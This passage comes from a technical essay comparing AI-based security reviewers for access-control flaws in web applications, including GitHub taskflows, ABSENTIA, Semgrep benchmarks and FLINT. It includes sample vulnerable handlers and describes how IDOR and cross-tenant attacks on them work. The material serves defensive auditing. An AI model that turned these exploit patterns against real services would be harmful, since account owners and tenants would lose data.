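On 11 applications, RoleCast found 13 exploitable vulnerabilities and raised 3 false alarms. Without grouping by role, it would have raised 34 false alarms, because it would have looked for administrators' checks in customers' pages. MACE applied the same idea in 2014.

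Language models can make subtler comparisons than RoleCast, which looks for missing checks and isn't designed to catch ones that are too weak. GitHub tested its audit agent on Outline, an application for shared documents, and the agent found a weak check on the first run. Adding a user to a document required the permission `manageUsers`, but adding a group required only `update`, which every collaborator with write access has. Such a collaborator could become an administrator of the document by adding a group they belonged to and giving it administrator rights.

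An inconsistency isn't always a vulnerability. GitHub's agent also noticed that one application let users duplicate documents they could only read, but correctly dismissed the finding because those users could already copy and paste the text.

Comparing handlers with one another fails when the author agent made the same omission in most or all of them. Suppose that ten handlers change invoices and only four compare accounts. RoleCast would leave the account comparison out of its inferred policy because fewer than half of the handlers make it, so the six unsafe handlers would pass. If none of the ten compares accounts, there is no correct handler to compare them with. RoleCast does report code that reaches a database write with no check at all, but that wouldn't help if all ten handlers check the login. An author agent that writes all ten in one session could easily repeat the same mistake.

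The audit by Deng and colleagues suggests that giving the reviewer the intended policy matters a good deal. Comparing entry points can reveal uneven protection, but that caused far fewer of the vulnerabilities the audit found than knowledge defects did. An author that doesn't recognise the need for a rule may not enforce it anywhere.

Comparison also fails when the author agent invented the policy. If nobody specified what the billing company's staff may do, the author agent might decide that they can delete invoices, then write handlers, tests and documentation to match. The reviewer would find that all three agree, but only because the same agent wrote them. *A Security Policy Oracle* describes comparing separate implementations of the same software. This is a stronger check because separate programmers are less likely to make the same omission, but hardly any billing service has a second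 implementation.

### GitHub's audit taskflows

GitHub Security Lab, the research team behind the Outline finding, publishes its audit agent as open source. The team divides an audit into small tasks, which it writes down in files called taskflows. A program runs the tasks in order and stores the results in a database for later tasks to use. GitHub gives two reasons for not using one long prompt: a model can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and it often skips parts of a complicated job. An audit has these steps:

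1. Components: the model divides the repository into parts by function, since one repository may hold several programs with different security boundaries.
2. Entry points: it lists where each component receives untrusted input. For web applications, it also records the method and path of each request.
3. User actions: it lists what a user can do in normal operation, so that later tasks can recognise a gain in privilege.
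4. Intent: it notes what each component is for. A tool designed to run its user's scripts isn't vulnerable just because it runs them.
5. Suggestions: for each component, it proposes types of vulnerability that are likely there. The instructions forbid it to investigate them yet.
6. Audit: with a fresh context, it examines each suggestion and treats it as unproven. To report a vulnerability, it must give a realistic attack, with files and line numbers, and state what the attacker gains. The prompt tells it that finding nothing is acceptable.
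7. Validation: a researcher checks the result by hand before reporting it.

In the first four steps, the model builds a threat model, which describes who might attack the program, where, and what they could gain. These steps supply the two inputs a review needs, an inferred policy and a list of entry points.

GitHub published results from more than 40 repositories, mostly web applications with many users. The model suggested 1,003 issues and marked 139 as vulnerabilities, or 91 without duplicates. The researchers couldn't reproduce 20 of these and rejected 52 as low in severity. They judged the other 19 serious enough to report, and later runs brought the total reported to over 80. Precision is 78% if the low-severity issues count as real errors, or 21% if only the serious ones count. Some false alarms arose because the model missed one of several layers of authentication.

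Access control was the largest category, with 241 suggestions, of which the model marked 38 as vulnerabilities. These counts come from before the manual check, and GitHub doesn't break down the final 19 by category, so it's unclear how many of the access-control findings were real. GitHub gives no recall figure. The audit works through suggested issues rather than the list of entry points, so the model may complete a run without examining every endpoint. GitHub recommends running the audit more than once, perhaps with different models, because a second run sometimes gives entirely different results.

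In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, GitHub security researcher Peter Stöckli says that earlier models needed more instruction for the same task, but that it is possible to "overprompt" current models and restrict their creativity too much. His team therefore tests prompts against each other and removes any added instruction that brings no benefit. Stöckli gives no figures for the size of the effect.

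A long list of error patterns directs a model's search and may draw its attention away from anything not on the list. That doesn't seem to be a reason to withhold the access matrix, which supplies facts the model would otherwise have to guess. Stöckli says his team seldom discards the agent's threat model but sometimes adds information from other sources at that stage. An approved matrix would fit well there.

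He also says maintainers fix 95% of what the team reports, which he attributes partly to manual validation and a working demonstration of each flaw. The figure reflects the quality of the reports people send after discarding most of the agent's findings.

### Reviewing a change or the whole repository

GitHub's taskflows read a whole repository, which can take an hour or two for a medium-sized one. Reviewing a single change is a much smaller job. GitLab's *Security Review Flow* describes an agent, now in public beta, that reviews single changes for missing authorization and other logic errors. A developer requests a review of a merge request, which is a proposed change. The agent reads the changed lines, the original files, the discussion and related code, and then a separate pass checks whether each finding is a false alarm. The agent posts comments beside the relevant lines, or in a private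 note if the project is public, and never approves a change. GitLab estimates that a small change takes about 16 model calls and a large one about 40.

The agent can look beyond the change, but there is a fixed limit on how much it can search and read. GitLab warns that the agent may not fully cover a very large change, and that a review without findings doesn't prove the change is secure. During the beta, the agent runs only on request, so a team that wants every change reviewed has to request each review, including for changes that an author agent produces overnight.

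Reviewing a change works well for spotting a new route without a check or a deleted check, but less well for finding older handlers that the change should also have protected, or for judging how far a small edit reaches. Duarte and colleagues measured that reach by the share of ABSENTIA's earlier verdicts that could be reused after a change. ABSENTIA keeps its verdict on a route only if none of the files the route depends on has changed. In the median case, it could keep 37% of the verdicts. It kept at least 70% in 9 of the 30 cases, but none in 8, because the change touched a file that most routes depend on. The changes were security fixes applied in reverse, so the results might differ for ordinary changes.

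It makes sense to review the whole repository once, keep a list of entry points with the result for each, and use every later change to decide which results have expired. A new route needs a review, and even a one-line edit to a shared permission function requires another look at every route that calls it. Results can also expire when the policy changes but the code doesn't. If the billing company decides that only managers may read invoices, every handler that lets other employees read them becomes wrong, and a reviewer that checks only code changes will miss this because no code has changed.

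### Row policies, cloud roles and build tokens

For privilege boundaries outside web routes, the list of entry points contains different things:

| Boundary | What to list | A question for the billing service |
|---|---|---|
| Row policies | Every table, view and database function that a caller can use, with the permitted commands for each database role | Can a bakery user's session read, add, change or delete a row that belongs to the law firm? |
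| Cloud roles | Every role, the people and programs that can take it on, and the actions and resources it allows | Can the program that makes PDF files read anything besides invoices? |
| Build tokens | Every build workflow, the events that start it, its permissions and secrets, and the other workflows that call it | Can an outsider's proposed change start a job whose token can alter the repository? |

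With row policies, the database automatically adds the policy's condition to each query (*Compliance in Databases*, 2026). Teams can also enforce rules through functions and through views, which are stored queries that callers use like tables. A reviewer that lists only the tables would miss a view that returns every account's invoices.

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) tested whether models obey row-level rules when they write database queries, in a small experiment with 298 combinations of a question and a role from five databases. GPT-5 broke the rules in about 2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in about 3%, compared with 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 50% for DeepSeek-Coder. The better models could evidently follow a stated rule most of the time. But the experiment did not test code review, and a model that writes compliant queries might still overlook a policy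 of `USING (true)` in someone else's code.

The results from web applications are weak evidence of how well a reviewer would check cloud roles. Like row policies, these roles may exist only in a provider's control panel, outside the repository.

GitHub used AI taskflows to sort through alerts from CodeQL, its static analyser, about GitHub Actions, its build service. The alerts concerned workflows that might run an outsider's code with high privileges. For each one, the model recorded which events start the workflow, what permissions and secrets it has, whether it is disabled, and which other workflows call it. These details often determine whether an alert is real. For example, a workflow started by the event `pull_request_target` runs with privileges, while one started by `pull_request` doesn't. Many false alarms concerned workflows with checks that let only maintainers start them. Programmers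 write these checks in too many ways for a fixed rule to recognise.

The team found about 30 real vulnerabilities over a few months, mostly using Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is well behind current models. That total includes some in JavaScript code, and GitHub doesn't give a separate number for build workflows. The model only judged alerts that CodeQL had already raised, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could find a dangerous workflow that CodeQL had missed.

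## General and specialist review compared

In a general review, a coding agent looks for security errors in a repository or a change and chooses for itself what to read. A specialist review uses an agent whose instructions, tools or harness somebody built for authorization errors. (The harness is the program around a model that decides what the model reads, in what order, and what it must report.) "Specialist" can therefore mean four different things:

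- Instructions: the prompt describes authorization errors and suggests how to search for them.
- Division of the work: the harness splits the application into parts, such as single routes, and gives each part to a fresh agent.
- Added program analysis: an ordinary program lists the routes, or traces a value from the request to the database, and passes the results to the model.
- A different model: the reviewer runs on a stronger model, or on one trained for security work.

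A product can combine all four, so comparing two products doesn't show which of the four made the difference. So far, experiments that change one thing at a time suggest that dividing the work helps most, because it makes the reviewer look at every route. Better instructions help too, and a stronger model seems to reduce false alarms more than missed errors.

### General agents on 11 Python applications

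Semgrep, which makes the static analyser of the same name, has published the longest series of tests. *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested two general agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini, on 11 open-source Python web applications with more than 800,000 lines of code in total. Semgrep's researchers told the agents that somebody had reported several vulnerabilities of a given type, such as IDOR, and asked them to find every one, without listing routes or suggesting where to look. The researchers then checked all 445 reports by hand and tested most of the IDOR reports on running applications.

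Of Claude Code's 59 IDOR reports, 13 were correct, a precision of 22%. This was its highest precision among six types of vulnerability; for SQL injection, 2 of its 38 reports were correct. Codex reported five IDORs, all false alarms. Ten of Claude Code's 13 correct IDOR reports came from a single application, where it had no false alarms for IDOR. On the other ten applications, 3 of its 49 IDOR reports were correct. The prompt may have encouraged false alarms, since it told the agent that the vulnerabilities existed.

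A follow-up, Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), sorted the same 59 reports by where each application kept the relevant authorization logic:

| Where the authorization logic was | Claude Code's reports | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16 | 11 |
| In one function or file | 6 | 3 |
| Spread across several files | 19 | 0 |
| In middleware or the framework | 18 | 0 |

Claude Code was often right when there was no authorization check or when the check was nearby. When the check was in another file or ran automatically, all 37 of its reports were false alarms. In one, a handler fetched a project by its number with no visible check, but the function it called compared the project's owner with the caller. The last column adds up to 14, although Semgrep gives the total as 13 everywhere else, so one row is probably off by one, which doesn't change the pattern.

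These figures measure only precision. Semgrep couldn't measure how many errors the agents missed, so the two zeros don't show that Claude Code overlooked real errors in those categories, which may not have contained any.

One of the real errors was a subtle one, in the conference-management application Indico. Carried over to the billing service, it would look roughly like this:

```python
def get_profile(user, user_id):
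    user = User.query.get_or_404(user_id)
    if not user.can_be_viewed_by(user):
        abort(403)
    return user.to_dict()
```

The function receives the caller as `user`, but its first line overwrites that variable with the requested account. The check then tests whether the account may view itself, which is always true, so anyone can read anyone's profile. A static analyser has no standard rule for this, and a person could easily miss it, but all the evidence is within five lines.

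Semgrep also ran the IDOR search three times on three of the applications, using the same prompt and code each time. On the application with the ten correct reports, the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep's explanation is that an agent reading a large repository has to summarise what it has read to make room for more, and loses details such as function names. That is plausible, but Semgrep didn't test it.

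The models in these studies are more than a year old, and both companies have since released several stronger ones, so the 22% figure does not show how precise current agents are. A slightly later model, GPT-5-Codex, did little better than o4-mini, with 2 real IDORs in 44 reports. By mid-2026, however, Semgrep measured precision of around 70% for general agents, though their recall was still low.

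### How ABSENTIA works through an application

ABSENTIA, the audit tool by Duarte and colleagues, mainly changes how the work is divided. It runs on MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model, which means that an organisation can download it and keep its code on its own machines. An audit has these steps:

1. Profiling: an agent reads the directory layout, the list of dependencies and the import statements. It reports the framework, the database libraries and the login libraries. It also works out how the application decides who may see which records, for example by ownership, by ranked roles, or by both.
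2. Route extraction: two agents independently read the routing and handler files and write search patterns for this particular application. The patterns cover route declarations, values from the request, database queries and access checks. An ordinary program runs both sets of patterns and records every match by file and line. The result is a map that links each route to its handler and to the checks and queries behind it.
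3. One agent per route: a fresh agent receives the map's entry for one route. It reads the handler and follows the calls into other files as far as it needs to.
4. Stating properties: the agent writes down, in plain language, what the route must guarantee. It then looks for the code that is supposed to enforce each guarantee.
5. Constructing a request: for each property, the agent tries to describe a request that the route would accept and the property forbids. If it succeeds, it reports the property, the lines involved, the request, any preconditions and the effect. If the code enforces the property, it reports nothing.
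6. Combining routes: another agent looks at pairs of findings that involve the same file. One route might let callers store a file under any name, and a second might serve stored files without checking them. Neither is serious alone, but together they let an attacker choose what the application sends to other users.

On the flawed invoice handler, the agent might write that only the account that owns an invoice may receive it. It would then look for code that enforces this rule and find only `@login_required`, so it would describe a bakery employee requesting invoice 1042 and receiving the law firm's data. On the corrected handler, it should be unable to construct such a request, because the query filters by account. ABSENTIA never runs the application, so the agent only describes the request.

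The stated properties are still guesses at the policy, but writing them down lets a maintainer see which rule the agent applied.

### Where ABSENTIA's gain comes from

Duarte and colleagues tested ABSENTIA on BAC-BENCH, their benchmark of 30 authorization errors from 25 open-source web applications in Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. Fifteen are cases of CWE-639, like the invoice flaw, and ten are cases of missing authorization. The projects published all 30 errors between July 2025 and June 2026. MiniMax-2.5 probably hadn't seen them in training, because its developers say the training data for its model family ends in June 2025, though they don't give a date for this version.

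To decide whether a tool had found an error, a program first discarded reports about unrelated files and routes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the remaining reports with the published description of the error, without being told which tool had written them. A security researcher repeated 85 of these comparisons and agreed with the model on 81.

ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 errors. It also reported two of those errors in the fixed versions, so its paired detection was 17. A general agent on the same model found 3 errors and reported none of them in the fixed versions. CodeQL and Semgrep's analyser found none. Semgrep's analyser made 6,398 reports on the vulnerable versions, but only 66 concerned the right file or route, and none of those described the error.

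An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, shows where the gain comes from:

| Configuration | Errors found | Reports per application | Precision, as judged by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with properties and requests | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

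Nearly all of the gain in recall comes from giving each route to its own agent. The agents in the middle row only had to name a type of weakness and give a reason. Agents that had to state properties and construct requests found one more known error overall, a difference small enough to be chance. They also produced about a third fewer reports, which saves maintainers a good deal of reading.

It's less clear that the discarded reports were the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.8 judged precision from samples of the reports, and a security reviewer judged some of the same reports without seeing the model's decisions. On the 73 reports that both treated as claims about authorization, the model confirmed 50% of those from the full system and 43% of those from the version without properties and requests. The reviewer confirmed 42% and 43%, respectively. The reviewer's judgments didn't reproduce the gain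 in precision, but the sample is small, so a modest gain is still possible.

The general agent's problem was stopping too early rather than judging code badly, since it had the highest precision in the table. Duarte and colleagues allowed it 200 turns, each a round of reading a result and choosing the next action, but it used 59 on average. In 24 of the 30 runs it reported that it was finished, and in the other six it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The model judged about four of the general agent's reports per application to be sound, compared with about 39 of ABSENTIA's.

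However, the two configurations did not use equal effort, because ABSENTIA starts an agent for every route, while the general agent ran once. Duarte and colleagues report no test in which the general agent ran repeatedly until it had cost as much as ABSENTIA. Repeated runs might close some of the gap, since Semgrep found in 2025 that repeating a prompt produced new findings. But Semgrep also found that the answers eventually began to repeat, so repeated runs probably wouldn't do as well as working through a list of routes.

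Of the 11 errors ABSENTIA missed, three were on routes missing from its map. For the other eight, an agent received the right route but didn't report the error. Once every route is assigned to an agent, poor judgement becomes the larger cause of missed errors, and a stronger model might improve that judgement.

### A stronger model, repeated runs and cost

Duarte and colleagues gave the 27 vulnerable routes on the map to Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model than MiniMax-2.5. Sonnet 5 reported 22 of the errors, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5, but missed at least one that MiniMax-2.5 had found. Repeated runs of a single configuration can also differ by three errors. When Sonnet 5 redid the mapping for the three missing routes, it found none of them.

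A stronger model may do more to reduce false alarms. On a set of Python test cases for injection errors, replacing MiniMax-2.5 with Sonnet 5 cut the share of safe cases that ABSENTIA flagged from 42% to 14%. The change also raised the share of vulnerable cases it found from 85% to 95% and multiplied the cost by 6.2. There is no comparable false alarm rate for authorization, because measuring it requires a list of routes known to be safe, which real applications don't include.

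The injection tests also show that ABSENTIA is not narrowly specialized in authorization. Duarte and colleagues ran it unchanged, and it did better than every other tool they tested in Python, though CodeQL and the model-assisted tool IRIS did better in Java. Its advantage seems to come mainly from how it works through an application, and relatively little from instructions about access control.

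Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA five times on each of the eight smallest applications, those with fewer than 100 routes, to see how much results vary. On six of them it gave the same answer every time, finding the known error in four and missing it in two. The average run found 68% of the eight errors, and the five runs together found 75%, so repeating the audit added little on these applications. Results might vary more on larger applications, but the team ran those only once because of the cost.

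An audit cost a median of $44. Costs ranged from $2 to $316, depending mainly on the number of routes, at about $0.20 per route. The main Claude Code runs in Semgrep's first 2025 study cost $114 in total for all 11 applications and all six types of vulnerability. Prices and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but reading every route clearly costs more than letting an agent decide when to stop.

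### Semgrep's tests with the model held constant

Semgrep sells its own specialist reviewer, Semgrep Multimodal, which divides the work and uses program analysis. In an earlier version that Semgrep described in 2025, the analyser listed all routes and their handlers, and the agent looked for login checks, permission calls and role checks. For routes that seemed to lack these checks, the analyser then traced how values from the request travelled through the code, and the model judged whether the access was safe.

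Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (June 2026) tested one model, Claude Opus 4.8, in three set-ups. Claude Security is Anthropic's harness for security review.

| Set-up for Opus 4.8 | Recall | Precision | Cost per real error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | 12.6% | 71.4% | $0.77 |
| Claude Security | 12.2% | 63.6% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal | 43.5% | 69.4% | $0.62 |

The post doesn't name the type of vulnerability, but its combined score for Semgrep Multimodal matches the one Semgrep reported for IDORs ten days later, so the two tests probably used the same data.

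With the same model, Semgrep's harness found about three and a half times as many errors as the prompt, with similar precision. Claude Security, also a harness, did no better than the prompt and cost 94 times as much per real error, so a harness evidently isn't enough by itself to improve results. Semgrep attributes its advantage to coverage. It says that models on their own miss up to 90% of endpoints, but doesn't explain how it measured this.

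The study's detailed prompt described the errors, listed common patterns and things to skip, and recommended a way to search. Improving this prompt took little work and roughly doubled the model's recall, but the model still missed seven errors in eight. A generic prompt can do worse. In 2025, Semgrep ran Claude Code's built-in command `/security-review` on three whole applications and found only one error, which wasn't an IDOR. However, Anthropic designed that command for reviewing proposed changes, not whole applications.

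Ten days later, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) compared more models. It scored each with F1, which combines precision P and recall R in a single number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is low whenever either of the two is low, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything or by reporting only the one error it is sure of. The results for IDORs were:

| Model | Harness | F1 |
|---|---|---|
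| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep Multimodal | 61% |
| Opus 4.8 | Semgrep Multimodal | 53% |
| GLM 5.2 | Simple, with a prompt | 39% |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% |
| Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Claude Code | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex (assumed) | 20% |
| Four other open-weight models | Simple, with a prompt | 17–23% |

GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The post's text says it beat Claude Code 39% to 32%, but the 32% figure does not appear in the table. It is close to the average of the two Claude Code rows.

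Semgrep's harness raised Opus 4.8's score by about 25 points and GPT-5.5's by about 41, although the GPT-5.5 figure relies on an acknowledged assumption about which harness produced its lower score. The choice of model also mattered, with a 22-point gap between the best and worst of the models that received only a prompt in the simple harness. Newer models didn't always score higher, since Claude Code did better with Opus 4.6 than with its successors. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 inside Semgrep's harness and lost to it outside, so a ranking of models in one harness may not hold in another. Semgrep warns that these results come from one task, one dataset and one run.

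These tests can't show how much of the gain comes from program analysis, because Semgrep's harness also divides the work. ABSENTIA's search patterns come from a model and its tracing is just an agent following calls, yet its recall rose sixfold when each route had its own agent. Perhaps program analysis helps mainly by producing a complete list of routes, and a simpler way of listing them would do nearly as well. None of these studies tested that directly.

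### The comparison with Claude Security and Codex Security

*Semgrep Multimodal Goes Beyond Authentication* (Semgrep, August 2026) compares Semgrep's product with Anthropic's Claude Security and OpenAI's Codex Security. Claude Security ran on Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model than Opus 4.8. All three products examined the same four repositories for IDORs.

| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 as reported |
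|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Multimodal | 59.9% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| Claude Security with Mythos | 13.9% | 80.1% | 23.7% |
| Codex Security | 11.3% | Not given | 17.7% |

Semgrep's F1 score doesn't follow from its precision and recall. With P = 0.575 and R = 0.599, the formula gives 0.689 / 1.174, or 58.7%. Claude Security's 23.7% and all the F1 scores in the June study match the formula. Semgrep may have averaged the F1 scores from its product's three runs, which can give a different result from calculating F1 with the average precision and recall. The discrepancy is small, understates the performance of Semgrep's own product, and doesn't change the ranking.

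The labels are a more serious concern. Semgrep scored the reviewers against 275 "manually reviewed positive and negative IDOR labels", meaning places in the code that somebody had marked as vulnerable or safe. It doesn't say who marked them, how the candidates were found, or whether the reviewers knew which tool had suggested each one. Semgrep was testing its own product, and if most of the candidates came from that product, the list would omit vulnerabilities it missed and make its recall look better than it is. The negative labels are consistent with this, because code is usually labeled safe after somebody suspects it and a reviewer rejects the suspicion. This is only a possibility, which Semgrep could confirm or rule out by publishing how it made the list.

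Semgrep also says it runs its benchmark continuously. If its engineers use the results to improve the product, they are tuning it on the test, an advantage the other two reviewers don't have. In July, Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* examined one repository and concluded that no model was gaming the benchmark. That finding doesn't resolve the questions about labels or tuning. BAC-BENCH is better in this respect because its errors come from published advisories, although the researchers who built ABSENTIA also created the benchmark.

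Semgrep's product had more than four times the recall, so it probably found more of the real errors, even if the exact figures overstate its performance. Semgrep says its product reported 63 IDORs that Claude Security missed, and that manual review confirmed all of them. In many, the application checked the wrong thing. In some, it checked access to a parent object and then changed a child object identified by its own number, like the invoice file in an earlier example. In others, it checked that a process was ready, but not that the caller had the right to start or approve it. Only 40 of the 63 appeared in all three runs, so a specialist harness doesn't remove the variation between runs.

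The three reviewers also suit different needs. According to a published summary of *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, a companion post by Evans, Paxton-Fear and colleagues, 144 of the vulnerabilities were confirmed and Mythos found 20 of them. At the stated precision, Claude Security would have made about 25 reports, including five false alarms, and Semgrep's product about 150, with 86 real errors and 64 false alarms. A small team without time for 150 reports might reasonably start with the 25, as long as it doesn't conclude that the rest of the code is safe.

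Semgrep doesn't say which model its own product used in August, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the model. The two results for Claude Security are better evidence of the model's effect. Its recall was 12.2% and its precision 63.6% in June, on Opus 4.8, compared with 13.9% and 80.1% in August, on Mythos. If the labels were the same both times, the stronger model made the reports more reliable but found only slightly more of the errors.

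### Why one endpoint is easier than a whole repository

General agents do much better when the endpoint is chosen for them. When Yang and colleagues gave them one endpoint at a time, Claude Code and Codex reached a paired detection of 79.6% and 74.3%, compared with 62.8% for FLINT, their own specialist tool, on the same model. In ABSENTIA's tests on whole repositories, the general agent scored 3 of 30. These experiments used different models and different errors, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of choosing the endpoint. The ablation by Duarte and colleagues is better evidence because it kept the model and the errors the same.

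Coverage explains most of this. A reviewer has to decide where to look and then judge what it sees, and general agents are much better at judging than at deciding where to look. The general agent compared with ABSENTIA used 59 turns on average, on applications with a median of 220 routes, or roughly one turn for every four routes. Checking a single route can require reading its handler, a service, a data model and a permission function. One turn may show the agent several handlers in the same file, but the agent couldn't have examined most of the routes carefully.

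Choosing where to look is especially hard for authorization errors, because a missing check leaves nothing to search for. So the agent reads what seems promising, finds a few plausible errors and reports them. This satisfies the prompt, but the agent keeps no record of what it didn't read. Larger models also struggle to find a place to look. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), none of five models, including three flagship models, found two vulnerabilities discussed in Anthropic's post on Mythos without extremely revealing hints.

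An agent assigned a single endpoint has a specific question and enough room in its context window to answer it. It can't switch to an easier endpoint or stop after three findings elsewhere. It still needs to be able to read other files, though. When Yang and colleagues gave the same model a fixed extract of the code around each endpoint and no access to other code, its paired detection was only 36.7%. Claude Code raised false alarms in 2025 for a similar reason, because it missed checks in files it hadn't considered. The harness should therefore assign the agent one endpoint without restricting which files it can read.

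GitHub's taskflows divide an audit by component and suspected type of error, which also narrows the question, but only dividing it by entry point ensures that an agent examines every listed endpoint. A general agent could in principle list the endpoints itself and start a separate agent for each one, and future models may do this without being told.

A team that already has a list of entry points can get much of the benefit of specialist review from an ordinary coding agent. The team can start one session per entry point, with the relevant rows of the access matrix and read access to the whole repository, and require an answer from each session. None of these studies tested that exact combination. The experiments by Yang and colleagues come closest, and they suggest it would find many errors that a single prompt about the whole repository would miss. It would also produce many more reports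 that somebody would have to check.

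## Checking that an access check really protects the object

When a reviewer agent examines an endpoint, the error most likely to mislead it is a check that looks right but applies to the wrong object. Of the 112 new vulnerabilities that Yang and colleagues found with FLINT, 41 had a check on the wrong object and 40 had no check at all.

### A permission test that always passes

One of these vulnerabilities was in an open-source business-intelligence platform. Its users can create personal access tokens, which scripts and build jobs use to log in on their behalf, and delete them later. Shortened and rewritten in Python, the handler that deletes a token looks like this:

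```python
@app.delete("/api/me/tokens/<token_id>")
@login_required
def delete_token(token_id):
    token = {"id": token_id,
             "owner_id": current_user.id,
             "organization_id": current_user.organization_id}
    if not can_delete(current_user, token):
        abort(403)
    Token.query.filter(Token.id == token_id).delete()
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

The handler calls a suitable permission function for the right operation and refuses the request if the check fails. But it builds `token` from the caller's own identity and the identifier in the request instead of loading the stored token, so `can_delete` always receives a token that seems to belong to the caller. The query then deletes whichever stored token has that identifier.

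The researchers tested the flaw with two ordinary accounts. When the first user tried to renew the second user's token, the server returned "not found", because the renewal handler searches only the caller's own tokens. When the first user asked to delete the same token, the server deleted it, and the second user's scripts could no longer log in. The deletion query doesn't filter by organization either, so the attack also works across tenants, though the attacker needs to know the token's identifier.

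Yang and colleagues showed this endpoint's code to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that FLINT uses, and asked for authorization flaws, but it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the permission test. Claude Code and Codex, which ran on the same model but could read the whole repository, both found the flaw. So the model can recognise this error, but missed it when given only an extract and a single question.

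Misleading checks take other forms too. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova (2025), in *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark*, present 33 flawed examples written for Flask, a Python framework. In some, the code checks one object and acts on another, or checks one item and processes many. The built-in rules of the static analysers they tried found none of the flaws. In one example, a helper function returns a different value each time the handler calls it. Carried over to the billing service, it might look like this:

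```python
def requested_account():
    value = request.json["account_id"]
    return value.pop(0) if isinstance(value, list) else value

@app.patch("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def change_invoice(invoice_id):
    if requested_account() != current_user.account_id:
        abort(403)
    invoice = Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id,
        Invoice.account_id == requested_account()).first_or_404()
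    invoice.memo = request.json["memo"]
    db.commit()
    return invoice.to_dict()
```

If the request contains a list of accounts, each call to the helper removes and returns the first one. Suppose the bakery is account 7 and the law firm is account 9. A bakery employee who sends `[7, 9]` passes the check with 7, and the query then looks for the invoice in account 9. The handler has an ownership check and a restricted query, and each would be sound if the helper returned the same account both times. Konstantinov and Iarlykanova say that language models can often follow such flows, but their slides give no detection rates for them.

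### How FLINT divides the work

FLINT uses a language model to describe the code and an ordinary program, the verifier, to decide whether each access is protected. It works in Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python, without rules for particular frameworks. An analysis has these steps:

1. Endpoints: the model picks out the files that may handle requests, then names the functions in them that do. The verifier discards any name that it can't find in the code.
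2. Code for each endpoint: the verifier collects the handler, the annotations above it, the line that registers its route, and the functions it calls, down to two calls deep.
3. Certificate: the model lists the objects that the request selects, every access to them, and every statement that it thinks restricts the caller. It must copy each cited line exactly. The prompt tells it not to say whether the endpoint is vulnerable.
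4. Origins: for each value in a cited check, the verifier works backwards through assignments and calls to find out whether it came from the caller's identity, the request, a stored row or a constant.
5. Claims: the verifier accepts a cited check, refutes it, or marks it as undecided.
6. Authority: the verifier calculates what the accepted checks establish on every path to the access.
7. Objections: for each access that remains uncleared, the verifier adds any code it found missing and tells the model what is wrong, such as "no restriction cited" or "not on every path". The model can cite a new check, describe an attack, say that the access needs no restriction, or say that it can't decide. The verifier tests any new check in the same way as the original ones.

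In the token example, the model's first certificate listed the deletion but no check, so the verifier recorded the deletion as a finding and sent an objection. The model replied with the permission test. The verifier traced the values in the record, and because all of them came from the caller or the request and none from the stored token, it refuted the check and kept the finding.

FLINT has a specific rule for records built from the caller's identity. With that rule switched off, the model's reply approved the deletion. The example shows that tracing values can expose this pattern. But the verifier can't determine in general what a permission function means, so it might accept another misleading pattern that its rules don't cover.

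Two further steps can add findings but never remove them. If the only permission protecting an access has a name that suggests reading, FLINT prompts the model three times to decide whether the operation needs a more specific permission, and uses the majority answer. FLINT also compares handlers for the same type of object. If at least two of them have a stricter verified check that another handler lacks, FLINT prompts the model to decide whether that handler needs it too.

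This comparison revealed a missing check in Mattermost, a chat application whose Boards plugin lets teams comment on shared tasks. The vulnerability database GCVE lists one flaw that let editors delete other users' comments (GCVE, 2025) and another that let them change those comments (GCVE, 2026). In the version that Yang and colleagues examined, the delete and edit operations checked who owned the comment, but the operation for restoring a deleted comment didn't. Mattermost has confirmed the report.

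### Authority on every path

On the scale from none (0) to full (3), the caller's authority over an object starts at 0 and rises when a path passes an accepted check. Where paths meet, the verifier keeps the lowest value, ignoring any path on which the request has already ended. Suppose the billing service allows previews:

```python
invoice = Invoice.query.get_or_404(invoice_id)
if (request.args.get("preview") != "true"
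        and invoice.account_id != current_user.account_id):
    abort(403)
return invoice.to_dict()
```

A request can get past the `if` statement because the accounts match, which gives authority 3, or because it contains `preview=true`, which gives authority 0. The authority at the last line is min(3, 0) = 0. Reading requires authority 1, so FLINT reports the handler.

If the first condition were `not current_user.is_staff`, the result would be 3. The exception would then depend on the caller's own record, which the caller can't set in the request, so the verifier treats it as a privilege the application grants on purpose. The access matrix specifies whether staff should have that privilege.

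The verifier can't decide every claim, so it calculates the authority twice. Let auth⁻(o) be the authority over object o when only accepted checks count. Let auth⁺(o) be the authority when undecided checks from the certificate also count. For an operation that requires need(op):

- FLINT clears the access if auth⁻(o) ≥ need(op).
- It reports a definite finding if auth⁺(o) < need(op).
- Otherwise it reports a lead, which means that the answer depends on a check it couldn't decide.

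The full definition has further conditions, mainly that the checks must cover every value from the request that helps select the row.

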